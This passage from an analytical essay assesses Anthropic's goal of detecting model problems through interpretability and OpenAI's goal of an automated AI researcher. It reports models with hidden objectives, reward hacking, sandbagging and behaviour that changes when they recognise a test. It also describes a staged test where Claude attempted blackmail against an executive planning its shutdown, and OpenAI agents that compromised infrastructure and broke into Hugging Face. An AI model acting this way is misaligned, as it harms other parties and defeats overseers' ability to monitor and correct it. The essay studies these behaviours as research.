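| Invented documents | Examples and penalties | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | 3.8 percentage points lower |

Interpretability tools helped the investigator on the easiest targets but hindered it on those that hid their behaviour best. The worst tool, which pushed targets towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads.

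Some individual cases are more encouraging. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On the easiest version, the investigator found this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, in 8 with a list of active features, and in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped there, but the investigator found the favouritism almost every time with a black-box tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation.

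Sometimes an interpretability tool turned up the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. On the model that faked programming solutions, the feature list pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the answer. The investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed it. A stronger investigator might have caught it, so these numbers partly measure the ability of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents need a lot of help to use such tools well, and say that this may matter less as agents become more capable.

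Two features of the benchmark make the tools look better than they might elsewhere. All 56 targets had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so its success rate doesn't measure false alarms. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because they came from brief, narrow training, which tends to change a small and readable part of a model. A problem that grew during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

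### What an 80% detection rate is worth

A proper test needs sound models as well as flawed ones. Suppose a lab gives its detector 50 models with planted flaws and 30 without. If the detector flags 40 of the flawed models and 3 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

With only 50 flawed models, the detector's 80% could partly be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain relative to its size. It comes from three mistakes among 30 models, with an interval of about 3% to 26%. Both intervals use the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples.

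The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose 1 model in 20 has it. Among 1,000 models, 50 are then flawed, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models, so only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. That share would be about 55% if the true false-alarm rate were at the bottom of its interval, and 14% if it were at the top.

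Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the lab does with a flag. A flag is useful if it leads to a closer look, because it raises the chance that the model is flawed from 5% to 30%. But if a flag blocks a release, the lab will soon stop trusting the detector. The detector passes 865 of the 1,000 models, and only 10 of those are flawed, so an all-clear lowers the risk from 5% to a little over 1%.

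A false alarm becomes more likely when a lab looks for several problems at once. If it checks a model for 14 behaviours the model doesn't have, and each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%, provided the errors are independent. A broad "brain scan" therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate for each problem than a test for a single flaw does.

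Amodei gave no thresholds, but his sentence can be turned into a lenient test and a strict one:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems | Planted behaviours of known kinds | Deception, power-seeking, hidden goals and jailbreak weaknesses, including ones that arose in ordinary training |
| Detection | Above 50% even at the low end of the interval | Above 90% at the low end, for every kind of problem |
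| False alarms | About 10% or fewer | 1% or fewer |
| Other methods | Allowed, if interpretability adds to what they find | Not allowed |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The detector in the example would just about pass the lenient test, though a careful grader would want more than 30 sound models before accepting the false-alarm rate. With 50 flawed models, 32 detections are enough to put the low end of the interval above 50%. The detector would fail the strict test by a wide margin. A tool that met the strict test's thresholds of 90% detection and 1% false alarms would be right about 83% of the time when it flagged a model, again assuming 1 model in 20 is flawed.

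Checking strict thresholds also takes many test models. If a detector were tested on 50 flawed models, it would have to catch all of them for the low end of its confidence interval to exceed 90%, since one miss would put it just below. To show that false alarms are under 1%, it would have to examine about 380 sound models without a mistake. AuditBench has four models for each behaviour, and catching all four would put the low end for that behaviour at only 51%. Even if its tools were good enough, Anthropic would have to build a far larger collection of test models to demonstrate success on the strict reading.

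### Where the detectors stand

Since 2025, Anthropic has built tools that put a model's internal activity into words. One of them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has two parts. The first translates a pattern of activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description. Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had given a hidden motivation, which showed up in dozens of odd habits such as asking for tips. Noqta reported that AI auditors identified such hidden motivations 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time.

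NLAs have been more useful for finding out when a model recognises a test. Noqta says that during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs picked up signs of this in about 16% of tests involving destructive coding tasks and 26% of coding benchmark problems, although the model hadn't mentioned it. The figure was below 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and misbehave later. But researchers have no ground truth for what a model recognises without mentioning it, so they can only compare one method's results with another's.

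Gurnee and colleagues provide a second instrument, which they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change to those numbers would shift the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts. The result is a single table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then read a layer like this:

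lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here J · h estimates what the final layer would look like if the model acted on its present state in a typical context. The norm step puts the result on a standard scale, W converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives the researchers a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. Averaging over many prompts separates a general disposition to mention a concept from effects specific to one sentence.

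The lens and the NLAs agree fairly well about when a model recognises a test. Given one random moment that the NLAs flagged and one that they didn't, the lens scores the flagged moment higher about 85% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a problem that ordinary testing would have missed.

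They also tried the lens on models with planted problems. On the model that Marks and his colleagues had built, the words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared near the top of the list, even when the user asked only for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden objective, and an older, simpler lens found neither word in the flawed model. Another test model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became untrustworthy in ways that nobody had trained directly, so it more closely resembles a problem that arises by accident. On ordinary coding requests, its readout contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud". On requests unrelated to coding, the lens detected nothing.

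These results are clean, but they come from two planted cases, and the researchers knew what was wrong with each model when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice "bias" in a list of mostly unremarkable words. To support a claim about "most model problems", Anthropic would have to test the lens on a large mixture of flawed and sound models, with auditors who hadn't been told which were flawed or how.

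Gurnee and colleagues took a step in that direction by giving the lens to an AI auditor and asking it to assess 18 claims about what was going on inside Claude Opus 4.6 during six conversations. On four of the six, this auditor did about as well as one with NLAs. On a conversation about reward hacking, where the model gave a wrong answer that its scoring rule would reward, the auditor with the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the one with NLAs scored 10. The comparison favours NLAs because the researchers had used them to establish the right answers.

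The lens can't name every concept, because it works with single vocabulary items and many ideas take several. It may also miss behaviour that has become automatic. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares such behaviour to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, and says the lens covers less than a tenth of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't feel comfortable claiming that watching this part of a model would be enough to monitor its alignment.

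Anthropic already uses interpretability when it assesses models for release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on the model's abilities and risks published with it, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The researchers could see the bad behaviour without interpretability, but used interpretability to learn something about what was happening inside the model.

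Interpretability played a larger part in detecting problems in Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. All Things How reported that Anthropic thought the finding needed more work and had not fully resolved it before the release. A lab can therefore meet a goal for detecting problems and still release a model with a known problem that it doesn't understand.

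On the published evidence, Anthropic hasn't met even the lenient test. Interpretability tools averaged 46.9% on the easiest group of AuditBench models and reduced the success rate on the hardest, and the NLA auditors scored 12 to 15%. The lens could be much better than either, but its published results don't include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate across many models. In its July 2026 summary, Anthropic says it is "optimistic" that the lens can catch safety issues the company might otherwise miss. The summary doesn't mention the 2027 goal or how far the new work goes towards meeting it. Anthropic has also retired a separate alignment goal on its Roadmap that named interpretability.

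### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will ever find deception reliably. He made this argument in a personal capacity after reading Amodei's essay, and says he used to hold the view he now criticises.

Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people point to those flaws without asking whether interpretability has flaws just as deep. The view he criticises is appealing because a deceptive system can lie when questioned, and Amodei compares questioning one to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Faking its internal workings seems much harder, so it seems to follow that examiners should look there.

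Nanda thinks it does. Models store far more concepts than they have neurons, in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating the patterns make errors. Researchers therefore can't be sure they have seen everything that matters, even in a model that isn't deceptive. He also argues more generally that people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He admits that he is forecasting future research and could be wrong, especially if AI systems take over much of the work.

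By "high reliability", though, Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he has in mind systems far more intelligent than people. Amodei's sentence requires only that interpretability detect most problems, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. If Nanda is right, Anthropic can't build a scan that would justify trusting a superintelligent system, but it might still build one that catches three-quarters of the problems in the models of 2027. His argument does count heavily against treating the 2027 goal as a promise of safety.

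Nanda himself makes the point usually raised in reply to him, that interpretability doesn't have to be reliable by itself because it only has to add something to other methods. He wants a portfolio of imperfect safeguards that includes interpretability, which he values because its errors don't coincide with those of other methods. He also reproduced some of the Jacobian lens results on a freely available model, so he is not hostile to the field.

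Adding a second test helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. The interpretability detector in the earlier example detects 80% of flaws, and a behavioural test might detect 60%, each with 10% false alarms. If the two make mistakes independently, both will miss only 8% of flaws (0.2 × 0.4), so together they will detect 92%. If the behavioural test finds only flaws that the interpretability detector also finds, the total stays at 80%.

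If a lab adds a second method and counts a flag from either test, false alarms on sound models rise to 19%. With 1 model in 20 flawed, only about one flag in five would then be correct. If the lab requires both tests to agree, about 72% of its flags would be correct, but it would detect only 48% of the flaws. A lab should accept a flag from either test when deciding whether to investigate a model, but require both when deciding whether to scrap one.

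The AuditBench results give limited support to the hope for separate errors. The investigator's interpretability tools found the bias against AI regulation that chat usually missed, but the best black-box tools found it too. Interpretability has a clearer opportunity to help with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. In the blackmail experiment, too, the model's behaviour revealed no problem until testers interfered with its internals.

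Anthropic could settle much of this by choosing its test before it has results. It would ask outsiders to prepare a large set of flawed and sound models. Its auditors would examine them with every available method, and new auditors would then repeat the work without the interpretability tools. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how many of the problems were found through interpretability.

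## Following a goal before it falls due: OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028

Amodei's interpretability goal is one vague sentence that has stayed the same. OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date for its automated AI researcher but changed its description of what is due then. It's better to keep a record from the start, because anyone who waits until 2028 to grade the goal will have to pick one of those descriptions after seeing what OpenAI has built.

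### The announcement of 28 October 2025

Altman and Pachocki presented the goal on a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program".

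Pachocki came closest to defining the automated researcher. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, quotes him describing "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". OpenAI planned to build it through better algorithms, more computing power for models to use while thinking, and longer tasks. According to Harvey, models at the time could work on a problem for about five hours, and OpenAI was considering giving whole data centres to a single scientific question.

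In a post on X, Altman repeated the dates he had given on the livestream, but wrote "true automated AI researcher" where he had earlier said "legitimate". On the livestream he had only called the result plausible, which is a weak prediction because plausible things often fail to happen. In the post he called it a goal and warned that OpenAI might "totally fail".

On the same day, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave its nonprofit foundation 26% of the shares. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, pointed out that the change made it easier for OpenAI to raise capital. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for its $1.4 trillion computing plan, and the prospect of an automated researcher gave investors a reason to provide it. Investors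 were clearly part of the audience for the goal, though the timing doesn't show that OpenAI invented it for them.

### How the description changed

A record of a goal should begin with the speaker's exact words, in order of date, because reporters can add words when they summarize. Bellan and Harvey both wrote that OpenAI wanted a "fully automated" researcher, but neither included those two words in the quotation. The Decoder attributed a "fully autonomous" researcher to Pachocki without quoting him. Part of OpenAI's later retreat may therefore be from a phrase its leaders never used.

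| Date and speaker | Words | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, Pachocki | "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | Starting point |
| 28 October 2025, Altman | "true automated AI researcher" | Starting point |
| March 2026, Pachocki | "a whole research lab in a data center" | Clarifies the form |
| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | "a significant fraction of our research", with AI working "in tandem" with staff | Lowers it, if these words replace the original |
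| 6 September 2026, OpenAI | An automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" | Impossible to tell |
| 18 November 2026, OpenAI | Its call for public reporting doesn't mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement (paraphrase) | Leaves it where it was |

The March wording comes from an MIT Technology Review interview, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). It described the 2028 target as a system of many agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. This clarifies the October description, because nobody had said whether the researcher would be one program or hundreds.

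The change in June was more serious. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) still listed "Build an automated AI researcher" as a goal, but without a date. It attached March 2028 to an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by then. The date had moved from a goal to a prediction, and the prediction was easier to meet, because AI systems could do a large share of a lab's work without being able to carry out a single large project.

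OpenAI's agents might already be doing that share. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 days for every day its staff worked, about three-quarters of the combined total (3.1 ÷ 4.1). OpenAI met the June description nineteen months early if a "fraction of our research" means a fraction of the hours, but it still has a long way to go if the phrase means a fraction of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers to say who came up with the central ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it released on 18 November. Those working on safety monitoring and the later stages of training credited people with every idea they named. Some of those working on the earlier stage said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

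The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the June essay as OpenAI backing away from full autonomy, and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. The essay calls automating everything "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", which supports the social explanation. But OpenAI could have written the same thing if it had found the work harder than expected.

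In September, OpenAI again stated the goal with its date, reporting "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". It also said the researcher would work on deep learning and alignment, which settled the old question of whether "AI researcher" meant an AI that does research or something that researches AI. Harvey had taken it to mean original scientific research in general. The aim to build the system "safely" made the goal harder to meet, at least as written.

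"Under human supervision" could mean light or close oversight. If OpenAI's staff will approve a project, set its budget and read the results, the phrase only clarifies what the company meant in October, since a doctoral student also works under supervision and still does research. If they will check every step and intervene whenever the system gets stuck, the system will be a very good assistant, and OpenAI will have weakened its goal. Kahn took the goal to be a system that sets its own research questions and needs less supervision than the intern, and OpenAI's text is consistent with that reading.

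The November statement concerns reporting. OpenAI had proposed that labs publicly track signs of recursive self-improvement, and the Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports the company's caution that this doesn't mean it intends to give AI full autonomy over its own development. In a September post quoted in Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*, OpenAI had said more bluntly that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Mint, citing the Associated Press, reports that some labs count any help from AI in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only AI that works towards it alone. OpenAI can therefore disclaim fully autonomous self-improvement and still build a researcher that produces a great deal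 of self-improvement in the broader sense.

### Writing the rest of the record

The other half of the record covers how to grade the goal. Someone has to write it before the result is known and fill gaps that OpenAI left, such as by putting a number on "larger." OpenAI's intern does tasks of up to a few days, so a researcher ought to handle projects that would take a skilled person about three months.

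To test whether OpenAI has met the goal, outside experts could choose 20 questions in deep learning and alignment, each about three months' work, and give them to both OpenAI's system and human researchers. OpenAI's staff would be allowed to approve the plan, limit the spending and stop the work if it became dangerous, but not to supply ideas or repair mistakes. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. Human researchers often fail too, so the fair standard is whether the system succeeds about as often as they do. With 20 projects the comparison would be rough, though still far better than arguing about the word "true". If the system succeeded on 10, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 30% to 70%.

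| Field | Entry as of 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Announced 28 October 2025; wordings as in the table above |
| Due | By the end of March 2028. The strictest reading of "by March" would be 1 March |
| Hedge | "We may totally fail at this goal" |
| Met | The system completes three-month projects about as often as skilled researchers, with people supervising but not supplying the ideas |
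| Partly met | AI does a large share of OpenAI's research, or completes projects of several weeks, but people still provide most of the ideas or often have to step in |
| Missed | AI does neither by the end of March 2028, and OpenAI gave no safety reason beforehand |
| Held back | OpenAI stops or slows the work for safety, and says so before the date |
| Met without its conditions | The system does the research, but OpenAI has not kept it safe or under human supervision |
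| Who could check | At present, only OpenAI. Outside evaluators could, with access to the system, its logs and the staff who worked with it |
| Notice of change | OpenAI has promised none |
| Latest evidence | OpenAI declared the intern goal reached in September. In November, it reported that people still supply most of the central ideas |

The two rows after "missed" are there because this is a capability goal. The public is usually worse off when a lab misses a safety goal, but may be better off if OpenAI holds back an automated researcher because it can't monitor the system properly. Recording that decision as a failure would encourage the wrong behaviour. OpenAI does have to give the safety reason before the date, though, because otherwise it could explain away any technical failure as prudence.

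Altman and Pachocki's June essay described the goal differently without saying so, and The Decoder found the change by comparing the new text with the old. Later changes will probably be unannounced too. OpenAI says it plans to continue being transparent about its progress towards recursive self-improvement, while protecting security and proprietary information, but this is a plan to publish measurements and doesn't oblige the company to announce a new date or definition. Anyone tracking the goal should therefore check each new OpenAI report for the words "March 2028" and record when they are missing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, posted on 21 September, lists an automated researcher among the company's main goals without giving a date in that list. This is weak evidence by itself, since OpenAI had repeated the date only two weeks earlier, but several such omissions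 in a row would mean more.

### Why others may not want OpenAI to succeed

Outsiders have more reason to hope that OpenAI's automated researcher fails than that Anthropic's interpretability research does, because AI that does AI research could set off rapid progress that people can't control. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from the main labs and universities in August and September 2025, just before OpenAI announced its dates. They write that many leading researchers expect recursive self-improvement to make AI more transformative than all previous technological revolutions.

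OpenAI also takes the danger seriously, and it has set a date for building something close to what its own policy warns about. That policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers severe risks from OpenAI's models. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI framework*, reports that the April 2025 version, from six months before the announcement, considered AI that becomes "recursively self improving" and warned of the "major acceleration" in research that would follow. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that careless self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

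OpenAI's main argument for building an automated AI researcher is that people need help with alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and that they probably won't develop one soon without more powerful AI. He adds that progress on alignment has usually accompanied general progress in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made early chatbots usable, and models that reason in words then let researchers monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

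That second example also counts against him, because the general progress that gave researchers this safety tool is now making it less reliable. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring a model's written reasoning, partly because newer models are better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down. He also observes that current training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Alignment is hard to measure, so if that pattern continues, an automated researcher will speed up capability work more than alignment work, unless OpenAI deliberately points it at alignment and accepts slower progress elsewhere. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI said how much of the system's time would go to alignment.

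Pachocki also argues that defenders need strong, well-aligned AI to secure computer systems against other people's AI, and he calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds the argument circular, since its answer to dangerous AI is to build more powerful AI.

The argument works for a single lab facing a fixed threat, but if every lab accepts it, each lab's progress gives the others a reason to hurry.

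His remaining reason, which has little to do with safety, is that OpenAI believes directing its research towards recursive self-improvement is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Pachocki writes that the company passes up work that would make its models better at mathematics because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes from the essay that developers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards self-improvement. So OpenAI can't describe the March 2028 goal as merely a forecast of where technology is going anyway.

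People who hope OpenAI fails can still use the date to argue for regulation or demand safeguards before the system exists. Altman's case for disclosing goals is therefore strongest for the goals that outsiders most dislike.

### Whether a public date makes it harder to stop

Announcing a date could also make the result more likely, through the same internal pressure that Karnofsky credits for Anthropic's jailbreak filters. At OpenAI, though, the people with the most reason to delay an automated researcher are the safety staff. A public date might also affect recruits and investors, and rivals could decide they have to move faster.

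The added pressure may be small, because OpenAI has commercial reasons to continue anyway and Altman's hedge makes a miss less embarrassing. The events of summer 2026 offer a partial test, since OpenAI had to decide, with both dates still in place, whether to stop training.

In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after seeing early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Some work was still on hold when the company described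 these events on 6 September.

OpenAI was therefore willing to stop valuable training despite its public dates. But its published figures imply that the August restrictions reduced the total computing power used by the reinforcement learning work under study by only about 2%. In the following week, the amount used for Astra-class models, which had been about a quarter of the total, fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI says researchers seem to have found other uses for the computing power, so restricting one model can make it safer to work with and still do very little to slow a lab's research.

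The July pause was broader, but it lasted two weeks, about 2% of the time that remained until the end of March 2028, and OpenAI could easily make that up. The company also stopped after its models had attacked another business, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a month before the target date because of a private warning from its own safety staff. No one can know whether it would have paused for longer if it had never announced a date.

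OpenAI's later results don't settle the matter either. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the field as a whole has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, but OpenAI's measurement period began almost a year before the pauses, so a brief interruption would barely change the average rate.

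Pachocki's essay, published the same day as OpenAI's account of the pauses, called for "extreme caution". He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He said OpenAI would hold back from further scaling on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* contrasted the essay with the acceleration figures OpenAI had released alongside it.

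The essay is good evidence that a senior leader at OpenAI can argue publicly for slowing down while the company pursues a dated capability goal. It also gives outsiders something specific to quote if OpenAI rushes. But as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes, Pachocki announced no immediate slowdown. He put no date on "much longer," didn't say what evidence would make OpenAI stop, and kept the automated researcher as the company's first priority.

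Pachocki says the core challenge of automating AI research is keeping people involved and in control, rather than just "getting there". OpenAI has set a date only for the part he considers easier. It could correct this by naming the alignment and monitoring results it needs before it lets the system run large projects, and by letting outsiders check whether it has achieved them. Staff who wanted to meet the March 2028 date would then have to finish the safety work first.

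## Grading a goal its author declares met: OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared one of its dated goals met. It wrote that according to "our measurements" it now had an automated research intern, more than three weeks before the end of the month it had named. OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, collected the data and announced the result. The claim may still be true, but checking it means repeating the grading, starting with what the company had said it would build.

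### What "intern" meant before the claim

In October 2025, Altman spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant", as quoted by Engadget, but did not define it. The Information reported Pachocki's version as AI research "on the level of a research intern", and later paraphrased this as an intern's level of skill. All of these descriptions compare the system to a person. A human intern at a research lab usually gets a problem from a supervisor, works on it for a summer and asks for help when stuck. OpenAI's audience could have expected a system that did the same, or one that only matched an intern on shorter tasks.

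Pachocki narrowed this down in March 2026, when he told Heaven that OpenAI wanted a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarised the interview as promising a system that could handle small research problems "by itself". Pachocki's quoted sentence doesn't include "by itself", but "delegate" suggests something similar, because someone who delegates a job expects to spend much less time on it than they would doing it themselves.

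In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI hadn't shortened the tasks since March, and the word "skilled" may have made the goal slightly harder. But "under human direction" is looser than "delegate", because it could cover anything from a weekly meeting to constant correction. The definition also gives no success rate, so read literally, it would include a system that finished one three-day task in fifty.

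The Decoder reports that Pachocki said in the same interview that AI could complete experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he still wouldn't "let it take the reins and design the whole thing". By his account, then, AI was already doing several days' worth of a person's work in March, as long as he handled the design. This makes the September claim easier to believe, but it also suggests that OpenAI set a goal its systems were already approaching.

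Altman's original post had one more condition, that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In its September post, OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. This omission matters less for the grade, since doing the same work on fewer GPUs would be a greater achievement.

### Three measures of use

OpenAI's most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company calculated it by adding up how long its coding agents had been running and converting the total into eight-hour days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Agents run in parallel and can start further agents, whose time also counts. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for 6.2 hours therefore reaches 3.1 workdays, even if three of the four produce nothing usable. An agent that took twice as long over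 the same job would add twice as much time to the total.

By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated these figures at the API prices it charges outside developers. Willison noticed that the median rose sharply in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase could come from a higher price per word or from curiosity about a new model.

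OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. The company acknowledges that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more knowledge. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out that badly designed or badly checked experiments produce more false leads, and that OpenAI's figures don't count reproducible discoveries or improvements that made it into a model.

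OpenAI could raise all three numbers by telling its staff to use more agents, even if the agents got no better at research. The numbers are still weak evidence of ability, because researchers are unlikely to keep giving work to something that wastes their time. The drop in requests for human help, also described in the September post, is less quoted but more persuasive. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels fell too, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. If the agents had given bad answers, researchers would presumably have gone back to asking people.

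### How OpenAI counted successes in September

To measure ability more directly, OpenAI used what it calls an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed and calculated how often agents succeeded in each group. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning some evidence of what happened, and excluded uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

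Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result considerably. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier counts 40 as successes and 40 as failures but can't decide on the other 20. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also be wrong about the tasks it does decide. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An AI grader could miss them too. OpenAI concedes that measures like this are complex to validate. It could have people regrade a few hundred tasks and publish how often they disagreed with the classifier.

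The grouping also depends on an estimate, because in most cases nobody has timed a person doing the task by hand. If the classifier estimates six hours for a task that would take a person three, the agent gets credit for a harder task than it did.

The most informative figure in the post counts against OpenAI's claim. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be anything from a reminder to use a different dataset to the idea that made the experiment work, so the figure shows that agents often needed help but not how much of the work people did.

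### What the November report added

OpenAI published a second set of measurements on 18 November, with estimates of how often agents finished tasks "on their own". From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A success in the September report could include human help, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

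Usage had grown much faster than the agents' success rate. Infobae reports that by October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Using runtime to measure ability would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Success also varied a lot by type of work. The table combines figures from the November report, as given by OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

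| Work given to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. An agent whose tasks were half monitoring and half writing code to serve models would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers changed the mix to 80% monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase. But it also said in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which could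 make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

The mix of tasks also matters because the definition requires "research tasks". OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Monitoring a training run for problems is useful work that a human intern might well do, but few people would call an intern who did only that a researcher.

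### From one day to a few days

OpenAI's headline success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. Its definition of the intern depends on tasks that take "a few days", which must mean at least two. Two to four working days are 16 to 32 hours, so these tasks are at least twice as long as any in the headline figures.

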